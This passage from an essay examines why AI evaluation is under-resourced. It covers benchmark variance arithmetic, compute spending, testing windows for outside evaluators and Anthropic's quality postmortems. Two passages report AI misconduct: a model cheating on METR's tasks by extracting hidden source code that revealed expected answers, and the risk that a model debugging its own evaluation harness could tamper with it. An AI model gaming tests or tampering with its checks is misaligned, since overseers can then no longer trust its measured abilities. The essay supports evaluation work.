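An evaluator compares two models by subtracting one score from the other, which adds their variances. If both models have the same s², the standard error of the difference is √(2s²/(nk)). The 95% margin is 1.96 times this standard error. When two models are equally good, chance produces a difference larger than this margin about one time in twenty.

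With 89 tasks and s² = 0.1, the margin for one run per task is 1.96 × √(0.2/89), or 9.3 percentage points. An s² of 0.1 would arise if a model solved 40% of the tasks half the time and got the same result every time on each of the others. A developer whose new model scores six points higher than the old one therefore can't tell from one run per task whether the new model is better. The next table shows how more runs would shrink the margin and raise a $40,000 bill like the leaderboard's.

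| Runs per task | 95% margin on a difference, 89 tasks | Bill that starts at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 points | $40,000 |
| 2 | 6.6 points | $80,000 |
| 4 | 4.6 points | $160,000 |
| 8 | 3.3 points | $320,000 |
| 16 | 2.3 points | $640,000 |

The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of k, the number of runs per task, so halving the margin takes four times as many runs and costs four times as much. The developer would need 87 runs of every task to detect a one-point difference. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost about $76,000 for a single agent.

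The formula treats the 89 tasks as the only ones of interest. A developer usually wants to know how the model will do on similar work that isn't in the benchmark, so the choice of tasks adds uncertainty that repeated runs can't remove. If the model scores 60%, the total variance of one result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Randomness within tasks accounts for 0.10 of that, and differences between tasks account for 0.14. Eight runs would reduce the standard error of the model's score from 5.2 points to 4.1, and no number of runs would get it below about 4.0. Adding tasks would reduce the error more, but people would have to write them, and running them would take more accelerator time.

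Some evaluators also repeat runs to measure reliability. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance of solving it eight times in a row. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, Ghosh and colleagues cite a drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, the second figure would be below 2%, so it must have solved some tasks consistently and others erratically. A company planning to deploy such an agent to customers would want to know which tasks it solves consistently, and would have to run each task more than once to find out.

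The leaderboard's team has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. Ghosh and colleagues also argue that the field wastes money by repeating work. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same models on the same benchmark, because none of them publishes logs that the others can use. Ghosh and colleagues recommend a shared format for complete logs, and claim that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. This seems right for tests that involve training, which nobody knows how to shorten. For other agent benchmarks, Ndzomga's filter already saves at least as much as reusing results would.

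### Waiting and engineering time

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning, writes in *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications* that development cost almost nothing on many of his projects until evaluation began. In his example of a small project, a typical query of 1,000 tokens costs one cent at $10 per million input tokens, so a developer who tries 20 ideas in a day and checks each on 1,000 examples spends $200. That price is still current for the best models. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, Anthropic charged the same price for Fable 5.1 in November 2026, although its cheaper Sonnet 5.5 cost $2.

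Ng adds that costs rose even more when a product succeeded and went into use, but that he was happy to see the higher costs. Serving costs come with customers, while a start-up pays for evaluation before it knows whether it will have any. This makes evaluation tempting to cut even when it costs less than serving.

Still, $200 is less than most software engineers earn in a day, and the waiting may matter more. Ng says that an evaluation on 1,000 examples can take tens of minutes or even hours. At half an hour each, 20 evaluations run one after another would take ten hours. The result may also be inconclusive. For pass-or-fail tests with s² = 0.1, the margin on a comparison with 1,000 examples is 2.8 points, so one evaluation can't confirm a two-point improvement. Ng also found that a language model's grades of free-form text were sometimes too noisy to show whether a change had helped. Because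 of these delays and unclear results, an engineer in a hurry has some reason to look at a few outputs and guess.

Agent benchmarks take longer. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, and that running its tasks one at a time could take weeks more. They cut both to hours by building a common harness that spreads runs across hundreds of virtual machines. They wrote the harness from scratch because no suitable system existed. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, setting up nine benchmarks by the old method would cost about $70,000 in labour, compared with $40,000 for running them. The $400,000 is an assumption, but labour would still cost more than the runs if an engineer cost anything above about $230,000 a year.

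Labour and computing costs are also connected, because a fault in the harness wastes runs that an organisation has already paid for. Kapoor and colleagues finished an expensive set of tests before discovering that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to discard the results. If they had run every task eight times, they would have lost eight times as much. It makes sense to have an engineer check the harness and read some logs before paying for repeated runs.

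Buying more GPUs shortens a test only up to a point. An agent taking MLE-bench gets 24 hours for each of 75 competitions, a total of 1,800 GPU-hours. The full set would take 75 days on one GPU and one day on 75 GPUs. Adding more GPUs would not make it faster, since each attempt lasts a day.

### Evaluation in developers' accounts

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing in November 2026 give an unusually good view of one frontier developer's costs. Compute was its largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Sacra puts compute and infrastructure at $9.86 billion in the third quarter. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing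 by 4x per year*). OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

The third-quarter figure amounts to $107 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of the leaderboard's entire $40,000 computing bill in 32 seconds, and the $320,000 for eight runs of everything in a little over four minutes.

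These totals include more than serving. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. The estimate relies on press reports of the company's late-2025 projections, and Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40%. If the estimate is roughly right, research used more compute than customers did that year, so evaluation inside a developer could be competing mainly with research for accelerators.

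None of these accounts reports evaluation separately. Forlini and Sacra give a single figure for compute and none for testing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the computing of five large developers between research and development and inference. A benchmark run is technically inference, since a trained model is answering requests, but most developers would probably count it as research. Evaluation could be a noticeable part of the research budget. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, use most of their research computing for work other than the final training of released models. That work includes evaluation, presumably alongside experiments and abandoned training runs.

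The closest published figure to evaluation's share of compute comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of three measures. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If research took half of all computing that quarter, which is a guess, that 6% would be worth about $23 million a week. But safety work isn't the same as evaluation, because it can include research that trains models to behave better and may exclude tests of how well a model writes code. That week may also have been unusual, particularly if a release was near.

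More detailed reporting would not necessarily show what evaluation costs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every computing job and publish totals by type. Its sample log labels jobs as research and development, external inference, internal inference or monitoring, and a job that runs a script called "evals.py" is labelled as research. The proposal is meant to check whether companies are slowing down work on capabilities, so it does not need to count evaluations separately. Anyone who wanted the cost of evaluation would have to find those jobs in the underlying log.

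### Who is short of money, and who is short of something else

Price considerably limits the evaluations that academics and small outside testers can run. Kapoor and colleagues cited their budget for leaving Claude Opus 4.1 out of their Online Mind2Web tests, and OpenAI made a cheaper PaperBench for groups that could not afford the original. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost over $150,000. Ghosh and colleagues note that one run of GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

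They also say that government AI safety institutes run out of money before they reach technical limits. This probably varies, since the same article mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute has run agent tests with millions of steps. Outside testers can get help from the companies whose models they test. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits to run its models, in addition to the grants they had from several foundations. The credits reduced their bill, but a tester who relies on them depends on the developer's continued goodwill.

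Price can't be what stops a large developer from running a benchmark a few more times before a release, but it could limit testing on a larger scale. One pass through the leaderboard's nine benchmarks costs about $4,400 per model. As a deliberately high estimate, if a developer tested 1,000 versions of its models a year, ran each task eight times, and used models that cost ten times as much to run, the annual bill would be about $356 million. A finance department would certainly notice that amount, but it is 0.9% of Anthropic's current spending on compute.

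The true cost also depends on how busy the accelerators are. A developer can run its own models for less than it charges customers, but when capacity is short, tests take up accelerator time it could have sold.

Capacity does seem to be short. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the supply of hardware to produce them. Sacra reports that Anthropic's profit margin fell in the third quarter of 2026 mainly because it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices. That purchase is evidence of scarcity, but it also shows that a rich developer can get more accelerators by paying extra. Evaluation needs relatively few accelerators, so if a large developer's tests are stuck in a queue, it has probably chosen to give them low priority, as the Shanghai laboratory did.

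Some evidence suggests that developers don't ration research by the price of tokens. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the work that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents at the prices customers pay. A company worried about small computing bills would be unlikely to let use grow this fast. However, this evidence is about coding, where researchers benefit immediately, and managers could be stricter about evaluations. The growth also adds to demand for the accelerators that evaluations use.

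Developers can't easily get more time before a release by spending more money. Suppose a developer finishes a model five days before its launch. Running MLE-bench takes the first day, and engineers spend the second reading logs and find a fault in the harness. They fix it on the third day and rerun the test on the fourth. That leaves one day to discuss the result and, if it is bad, to change the model or postpone the launch. A larger computing budget would not free up a day in this schedule, but checking the harness in advance would save three. Outside testers often have short deadlines as well.

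It is plausible that engineers are the scarcest resource, but this claim has the least evidence because none of these accounts includes the number of people who work on evaluation. Salaries are unlikely to be the obstacle. Ten more engineers at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in an hour. If a developer of that size has too few people maintaining its evaluation harness, either very few people can do the job or those who can are working on something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the second when other work brings greater rewards.

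## What practitioners and outside testers report

People who do evaluation work can describe details that financial accounts don't record, such as who maintains an evaluation harness and how many days testers had before a launch. Some are engineers who build products on models they buy, and others work for outside organisations that test new models before release. They aren't a random sample, though, and many have something to gain or lose by talking.

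### How product teams check their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a study of how engineers build and check agents that real people use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents in production or in a pilot. For the interviews, they started with teams they knew and widened the search from there. They advertised the survey at two industry events, through an online course and on social networks.

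Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark, which they define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring of the running system, and A/B tests, which compare two versions by giving them to different users. These methods mostly find faults after users have encountered them. Of the other five teams, one built its test set from scratch with experts' answers, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Pan and colleagues report monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests together in their main findings, so the study can't show how much more common monitoring is than testing.

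They also report that 74% of deployed agents depend on human checking, 52% on another model as a judge and 42% on fixed rules. These figures come from only 31 people, who had finished the main questionnaire and agreed to answer more. The question was which methods in their system "give you confidence your agentic/assistant system is consistently producing high quality outputs", so a team whose users approve every answer could tick "expert review" without ever having run a test. Sampling error alone is about 15 points either way. If all 86 had answered, the share with human checking could have been anything from 27% to 91%.

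Some of the teams without benchmarks had good reasons. In regulated fields with no public data, teams needed months of expert labelling to build a test set. One team customised its voice agents for each client, so no single benchmark would fit. Many teams also limited their agents' autonomy. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and a person who checks every answer partly replaces a benchmark. But seven of the 20 interviewed teams relied on expert review because their tests covered too little, and were still building test sets from scratch.

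The study is weaker evidence on whether teams neglect evaluation relative to serving. Seventeen of the 20 teams use closed models that someone else serves, so most have little inference infrastructure of their own to favour. Two-thirds of the surveyed agents are allowed to take minutes or longer to reply, so if these teams do too little testing, a preference for fast serving probably isn't the reason. Pan and colleagues also looked for agents that had reached users, so a team whose agent failed because nobody tested it would not appear in the sample.

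Engineers had similar complaints before language models became dominant. *The ML Test Score*, published in 2017 by Breck and colleagues at Google, is a checklist of 28 tests and monitoring practices for machine-learning systems. A team earned half a point for doing a check by hand and a full point for automating it. The final score was the lowest of the team's totals in four areas, so excellent monitoring could not make up for missing tests. In 2021 Sambasivan and colleagues, also at Google, interviewed 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States about the data behind high-stakes systems. Nearly all had seen neglected data problems cause damage later in a project, and the paper took its title from one interviewee's remark that everyone wants to do the model work.

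A team that buys a general-purpose model can now launch without labelling anything, so building a test set has become a separate job that someone has to ask for. In 2017, a team that trained its own classifier needed labelled examples anyway and could set some aside as a test.

### Who looks after the harness

None of the 13 findings that Pan and colleagues list concerns who maintains the tests, and published evidence on that question is thin. The most direct description comes from Red Hat, a vendor that develops an evaluation platform called EvalHub. It wrote in May 2026 that evaluators often have to maintain the evaluation tools themselves, which takes them away from their main work. Red Hat said that teams skip runs when a deadline is close, can't compare versions because the result formats differ, and keep their knowledge of the last run in "one engineer's notebook". It also said that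 most teams never get beyond scripts on a laptop, even when their product serves heavy traffic. Red Hat gives no data for these claims and is promoting a remedy, so its account makes the problem plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

The problem can arise even if every team does its own job well. Suppose a platform team, which answers for uptime and cost, makes its servers drop any request that takes longer than five minutes. Chat users get faster service and the team's dashboard metrics improve. But some of an agent's longest requests now fail on the evaluation harness, and the model's score falls by four points. Researchers, who get credit for better models, notice the fall and spend a week looking for its cause in the training data. The product team, which has a launch date to meet, doesn't notice because it tests with 40 examples of its own. The safety team runs its tests for dangerous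 abilities on the same harness, and a lower score on those tests looks like good news. Each team has done what its managers reward, but none was responsible for finding the fault, which makes this a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's neglected task spread over four teams.

A single enthusiast can hide weak evaluation infrastructure for a while. The person who wrote the harness knows that task 31 is broken, that the grading prompt changed in March, and that runs take forty minutes because one package installs slowly. If that person joins another team without writing this down, a successor may get a different score from the same model and not know why.

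Changing models makes this worse. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that their scaffolds, prompts and evaluations only worked well with one model's behaviour, and at least one team kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades broke its agent. An evaluation without an owner can therefore go out of date at the next upgrade even if its code hasn't changed.

Large developers have clearer arrangements, at least for deciding what the results mean. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model about its tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic names three teams that test for dangerous capabilities: Bio, Cyber and the newly formed Takeoff Intel. A fourth team independently criticises their report, and then the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive make the decision. In this description, Anthropic names nobody responsible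 for keeping the testing infrastructure working. It has said elsewhere that dedicated teams do that best, so it probably has some, but it is unclear whether they have enough time.

### Repairs under time pressure

According to the same system card, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model, to analyse the results and to "fix issues under time pressure". The company notes that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could tamper with the tests meant to measure it. It also warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. When that happens, even a harness with an assigned owner can end up with nobody who knows how it works.

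Anthropic thought the risk was small for this model, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals. If some of the tests behind that conclusion ran on infrastructure the model had helped repair, the argument is partly circular. Ordinary mistakes seem to me a more likely problem than sabotage, though the evidence isn't strong either way.

The admission is fairly good evidence of time pressure, since a company gains little by volunteering it. It doesn't show how many faults there were or how close to the launch they appeared. Anthropic ran each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks 15 times, in three batches at different times. With the variance assumed in the earlier table, 15 runs reduce the margin on a comparison from 9.3 points to 2.4. Since Anthropic could afford that much repetition, it was more likely short of time from people who understood the harness than short of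 money.

Some of the tests had also become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of security challenges, so Anthropic could no longer use it to track progress. To judge whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, which is weak support for such a large decision. None of the employees thought the model could do the job with current or near-future scaffolds, though some thought it could with a powerful enough one. An experimental scaffold had already more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test. Anthropic was paying for harder tests, so the problem seems to be that models are improving faster than people can write tests for them, rather than neglect.

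### How long outside testers get

According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. They also said that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to check for misuse. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on specialised data, is meant to show what a determined criminal could get from it.

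Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* adds that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. It also cites a 2024 report that OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests. If that is right, the testers lacked authority as much as time, because the company planned the party without waiting for their results.

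OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This answer is reasonable for tests that already exist, since Kapoor and colleagues' harness also used automation to cut running time from weeks to hours. It is less convincing for abilities that nobody has thought to test. Automation also makes the results depend more on the harness, which then needs more upkeep.

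Published dates allow a partial check. The blogger miclchen collected testing windows from system cards and testers' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The table gives five of these windows, plus the three weeks that, according to The Decoder, METR (a non-profit that tests frontier models) had with o3.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work took one week |
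| o3 (April 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks from first access to release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days |

METR's three weeks with o3 are hard to reconcile with the newspaper's "days". Both can be true if other testers got the model later or received a different version, but the newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how long each tester had. The table also shows no steady decline in testing time, though there could easily be one that six cases with different testers are too few to reveal. All the windows are far shorter than six months. Some of that difference is justified, because a modest update to a model that testers examined a few months earlier needs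 less work than GPT-4 did, but a one-week window would still have missed whatever took GPT-4's testers two months to find.

### Access on the developer's terms

By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days to do their work instead of the weeks they used to have (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model, with capped usage, with other testers.

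Short deadlines and shared connections make each other worse. Suppose a tester wants to run each of 200 tasks eight times, each run uses two million tokens, and the connection allows 500,000 tokens a minute. All the runs would take about four and a half days without sharing. If three organisations share the connection equally, each needs more than 13 days, and a tester with one week can complete only about four runs per task. If a fault in the harness spoils the first two days' results, that falls to about three.

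Writing the tests can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1–2 million before anyone ran it.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks testers face the short windows, limited access and high costs because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", he told Axios. Companies can also withdraw access. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

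Axios names Chan and Canal, but it doesn't name the testers who complained about deadlines or say how many there were. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist, while testers who need access to the next model have a reason to keep quiet. These biases work in opposite directions and nobody knows which is larger, so anonymous testimony can establish that short testing windows occur but not how often.

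Signed accounts are more useful here. METR (2026) describes its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is much more than a capped connection, but METR still could not produce a measurement it trusted. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

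METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the outside check depended to some extent on the developer's own evaluations. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR writes that it changed no conclusions at their request and calls the evaluation an excellent step forward. But it warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. OpenAI has since promised some outside evaluators "employee level" access, although its pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

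Outside testers see only part of the evaluation work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards and classes 68% of them as internal. That leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per card, and developers fund some of the organisations that carry them out. Few people inside the companies are free to describe the internal evaluations.

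### What happens to the findings

A tester with plenty of time and access can still have no effect on a release. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic study of whether companies act on outsiders' findings. Its researchers, Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, collected 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and evaluation organisations, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk.

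For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding.

Under these criteria, a developer that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded, as would one that had already found the fault itself. Testers may also report a problem privately and see it fixed before they publish, so it might never enter the sample. The 86% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of findings that companies ignored than to an estimate of that share. Still, a company that fixes a hazard after an outsider reports it has an obvious reason to publicise the fix, and companies clearly did so for only 25 of the 179.

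Governments did little in response to the findings. The researchers could document some effect on policy for 40 of the 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action. They compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend similar formal mechanisms for responding to findings and checking that repairs have worked. If AI companies had to record what they did about each finding, outsiders could tell unannounced repairs from neglect.

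## What incident reports show

When enough users complain that a model has got worse, its developer sometimes publishes a postmortem explaining what went wrong and how the company fixed it. Postmortems contain dates, motives and test results that outsiders rarely see. Two by Anthropic and one by OpenAI cover seven changes that made a product worse while people were using it. However, the companies wrote these accounts themselves, and they have an incentive to make their faults look subtle rather than careless.

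### Three faults in serving Claude

In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers than usual. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces this to three faults in the company's serving systems, which run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

One fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router started wrongly sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a new feature, prompts of up to a million tokens. After a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, the share of misrouted requests rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The router also tended to keep sending a user's messages to the same server, so some people got a string of bad answers while most got none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

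On 25 August a misconfiguration of the TPU servers triggered a fault in an optimisation meant to make them faster. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies and obvious syntax errors in code.

The remaining fault arose from an attempt to improve how the servers choose each token. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The server keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, then picks one of them at random. On TPUs, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the same probability could have different values in different steps. In a simplified example, a 32-bit step calculates a probability of 0.4005 for the most likely token and sets the cutoff there. A 16-bit step rounds the same probability to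 0.4004, so the token falls below the cutoff and the server drops it.

Anthropic had found tokens vanishing in this way in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second problem. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for some batch sizes it returned completely wrong ones. The fault depended on which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

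Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics missed the decline that users were reporting. McAllister's explanation is that the evaluations were not sensitive enough and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Some arithmetic shows how hard the misrouting would have been to see in an overall score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size δ between two versions, an evaluator needs about

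2s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

runs of each, where s² is the average variance of a run, as before. Suppose s² is 0.1 and the wrong servers lowered the pass rate by five percentage points. When 0.8% of requests went to those servers, the overall pass rate fell by only 0.04 points, and detecting that would take nearly 10 million runs of each version. Even in the worst hour, it would have taken about 24,500. But an engineer who sent one set of short test prompts to the million-token servers and another to the ordinary ones would have needed only about 630 runs on each. The five-point drop is an assumption, but dilution weakens the signal whatever its size. More runs of the same benchmark would have been a poor way to find this fault, while a small test aimed at each group of servers would have been cheap, if someone had thought of it.

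Users found the problem instead. Developers were sharing examples of poor answers widely on Reddit, X and YouTube by late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic thanks users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. Its privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read conversations. The company also had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected the load-balancing change made that day.

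Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and on 18 September finished extending the fix to the cloud providers that resell Claude. They reversed the TPU configuration after eight days. They withdrew the new token-selection code from Claude Haiku 3.5 after about ten days and from Claude Opus 3 after about eighteen. During the investigation they learned that the exact method of finding the most likely tokens was no longer too slow to use, so they replaced the approximation with it, although it was slightly less efficient. Apparently nobody had recently checked whether the approximation was still worth its risks.

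Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality evaluations on the systems that customers use, and better tools for investigating users' reports. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who doubted that evaluations were the right remedy and pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. A unit test could compare the approximate method's choices with the exact method's over many batch sizes, without any benchmark. Hearn was judging from the short code samples that Anthropic published, so he may have underestimated its testing. A unit test might also have missed a fault that vanished when debugging tools were on.

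Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, said that the company's serving had also had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. This complicates the claim that developers look after serving and neglect evaluation. Running on three kinds of chip gave Anthropic more capacity, but it also multiplied the combinations of chip, model and configuration that engineers had to check after each change. With three kinds of chip, five models and four typical batch sizes, there would be 60 combinations, so evaluation can fall behind even if nobody cuts its budget.

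### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, again attributes them to three changes, all to the software that Anthropic builds around the model, including the scaffold. The model and the API were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal evaluations had shown medium effort to be slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it also made users' allowances last longer. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it on medium. On 7 April the company reversed the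 change, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff.

This is weak evidence that evaluation was neglected, because Anthropic had seen the loss in quality in its tests and accepted it. Better tests might have measured the loss more accurately, but a pass rate doesn't measure how much quality customers would give up for a faster reply.

The second change concerned caching, the reuse of intermediate results from earlier messages. Anthropic's servers discard these results after a period of inactivity, so someone who returned to a long session used a lot of their allowance on the next message. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens. On 26 March Anthropic began removing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which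 left fewer tokens to process.

The program was supposed to do this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The change was meant to save tokens, but the bug also altered the conversation's history at each turn, which made the saved results useless and wasted tokens. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

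The code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's own staff. An ordinary benchmark run would probably have missed the bug too, since an agent in a fresh sandbox doesn't sit idle for an hour in the middle of a task. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested a public version. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April, after 15 days.

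Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but the software developer Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A simple test could set the program's clock forward by an hour, send several messages, and check that each request still contains the earlier reasoning. Such a test might have missed the problem because of the display experiment, but its absence suggests that Anthropic based its tests on a different idea of how people use the product.

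Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the faulty change, which suggests that the best model publicly available at the time would have missed the bug. This is only one example, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

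The last change was an instruction to be brief, which Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request) because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Engineers tested the new prompt for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations they had chosen, and released it with the model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

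Cost is unlikely to have stopped Anthropic from running that evaluation sooner. If the drop was three percentage points and s² was 0.1, an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,740 runs with the instruction and as many without it. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, that comes to about $6,400. It is harder to know which evaluation to run. Twenty evaluations of this size would cost about $130,000, and even a harmless instruction would have a 40% chance of producing an apparent drop outside the margin of error in at least one of them. Anthropic's own experiment with memory limits had shown that the test machines can also affect scores. A single drop of 3% is therefore easy to dismiss. This one could have been a false alarm, although its appearance in two models makes that less likely.

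As in 2025, users noticed first. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it towards editing straight away. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her report, but her work shows that someone outside the company could detect a change in behaviour from ordinary logs. Anthropic might have been able to track the same ratio of reading to editing, within the limits of its privacy rules.

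All three changes were meant to reduce the time or tokens each request used. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the caching change was really meant to cut Anthropic's costs, with latency as a convenient excuse. The company told *Fortune* that compute was scarce throughout the industry, which is consistent with this suspicion but doesn't prove it. Users also stood to benefit, since they had complained about the frozen screen and their allowances last longer when requests use fewer tokens. Whatever the motive, time and tokens are easier to measure than a decline in quality, which is the imbalance in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

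### What Anthropic promised each time

The table sets Anthropic's promises after the first episode beside what went wrong in the second and what it promised then.

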